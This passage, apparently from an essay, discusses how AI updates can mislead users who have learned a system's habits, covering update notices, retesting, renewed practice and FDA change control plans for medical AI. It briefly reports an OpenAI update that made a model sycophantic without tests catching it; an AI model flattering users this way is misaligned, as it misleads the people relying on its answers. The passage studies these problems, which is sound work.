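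When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the original board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, and those who saw the board with the largest difference did so 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. The researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm, so a warning alone was not enough.

The side-by-side displays gave no reasons for the agents' behaviour. People were better at judging the updates because they saw a revealing example, which is evidence against the strong reading of the claim. However, someone has to find that example. Solomon and colleagues could do so only because every move in their game had a known score, and no such score exists for good advice on a short story.

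A change in the environment is harder to notice than a software update because the machine stays the same. KataGo, a Go-playing program, was not being updated when Wang and colleagues attacked it, and only its opponent was new. The usual remedy is to retrain the machine for the new conditions, but that is a planned update that can upset what users have learned.

### Warnings, tests and practice

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations. These announcements help most if they address what users already expect. Telling the doctor that "accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%" would encourage her to trust the system more, but she needs to know that it has become less reliable for elderly patients.

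Developers may not know enough to write such a note. *What Lies Beneath?* (2025) points out that exhaustive testing can be impractical when people use AI in specialised work, so developers often release updates unannounced or with little information. A notice can also affect trust without improving judgement. Solomon and colleagues cite one experiment in which just telling people about an update helped to restore their trust after failures. In another they cite, people often kept trusting a model after updates had made it worse.

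New explanations do not seem to help users adjust to an update. Wang and Yin (2023) found in *Watch Out for Updates* that when an AI's explanations changed after an update, people followed its recommendations about as often as before. The change could affect how much they said they trusted the AI, partly by changing how accurate they thought it was.

Users can retest a new version on their own work. If an update breaks 10% of the cases they rely on, someone who tries ten of them at random has about a 35% chance of seeing no problem. With thirty cases, the chance falls to about 4%. But retesting only works for qualities the user thinks to test. OpenAI ran many tests in April but none for sycophancy, and it has since added some to its release process.

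Bansal and colleagues' experiment most directly supports renewed practice with the machine as a remedy, since workers' scores recovered as they learned the new errors. But the workers made real mistakes while learning. A pilot or doctor could make the same mistakes in a simulator or on old cases, provided they learn the right answer each time, as the experiments on machine advice also suggest. Practice is especially important for machines that work closely with people, because retraining can change the machines' conventions, just as separately trained Hanabi agents developed different ones.

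### Change control plans for medical AI

In medicine, a developer can get approval for some updates before making them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan that sets out the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The developer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each.

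For example, the maker of a skin-lesion classifier could plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras, and specify in advance which test images it will use and what accuracy the new version must reach. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and the kinds of change that still need a new submission. The law firm Knobbe notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

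Such a plan gives doctors a reason to trust the next version without knowing how it works, because the developer has to commit to its tests before seeing the results. But doctors can't learn from the plan alone where their habits have become dangerous. The update from 95% to 98% accuracy would pass any test of average accuracy, and a compatibility test might not raise concern either. If the new version is wrong on 2 patients in 100, and the old version was right about both, compatibility is 93/95, or about 98%. But if only 10 of the 100 are elderly and both errors fall among them, the doctor will be misled about one elderly patient in five. To prevent this, the plan would have to require separate results for each patient group, and the developer would have to tell the doctor about them before she used the new version.
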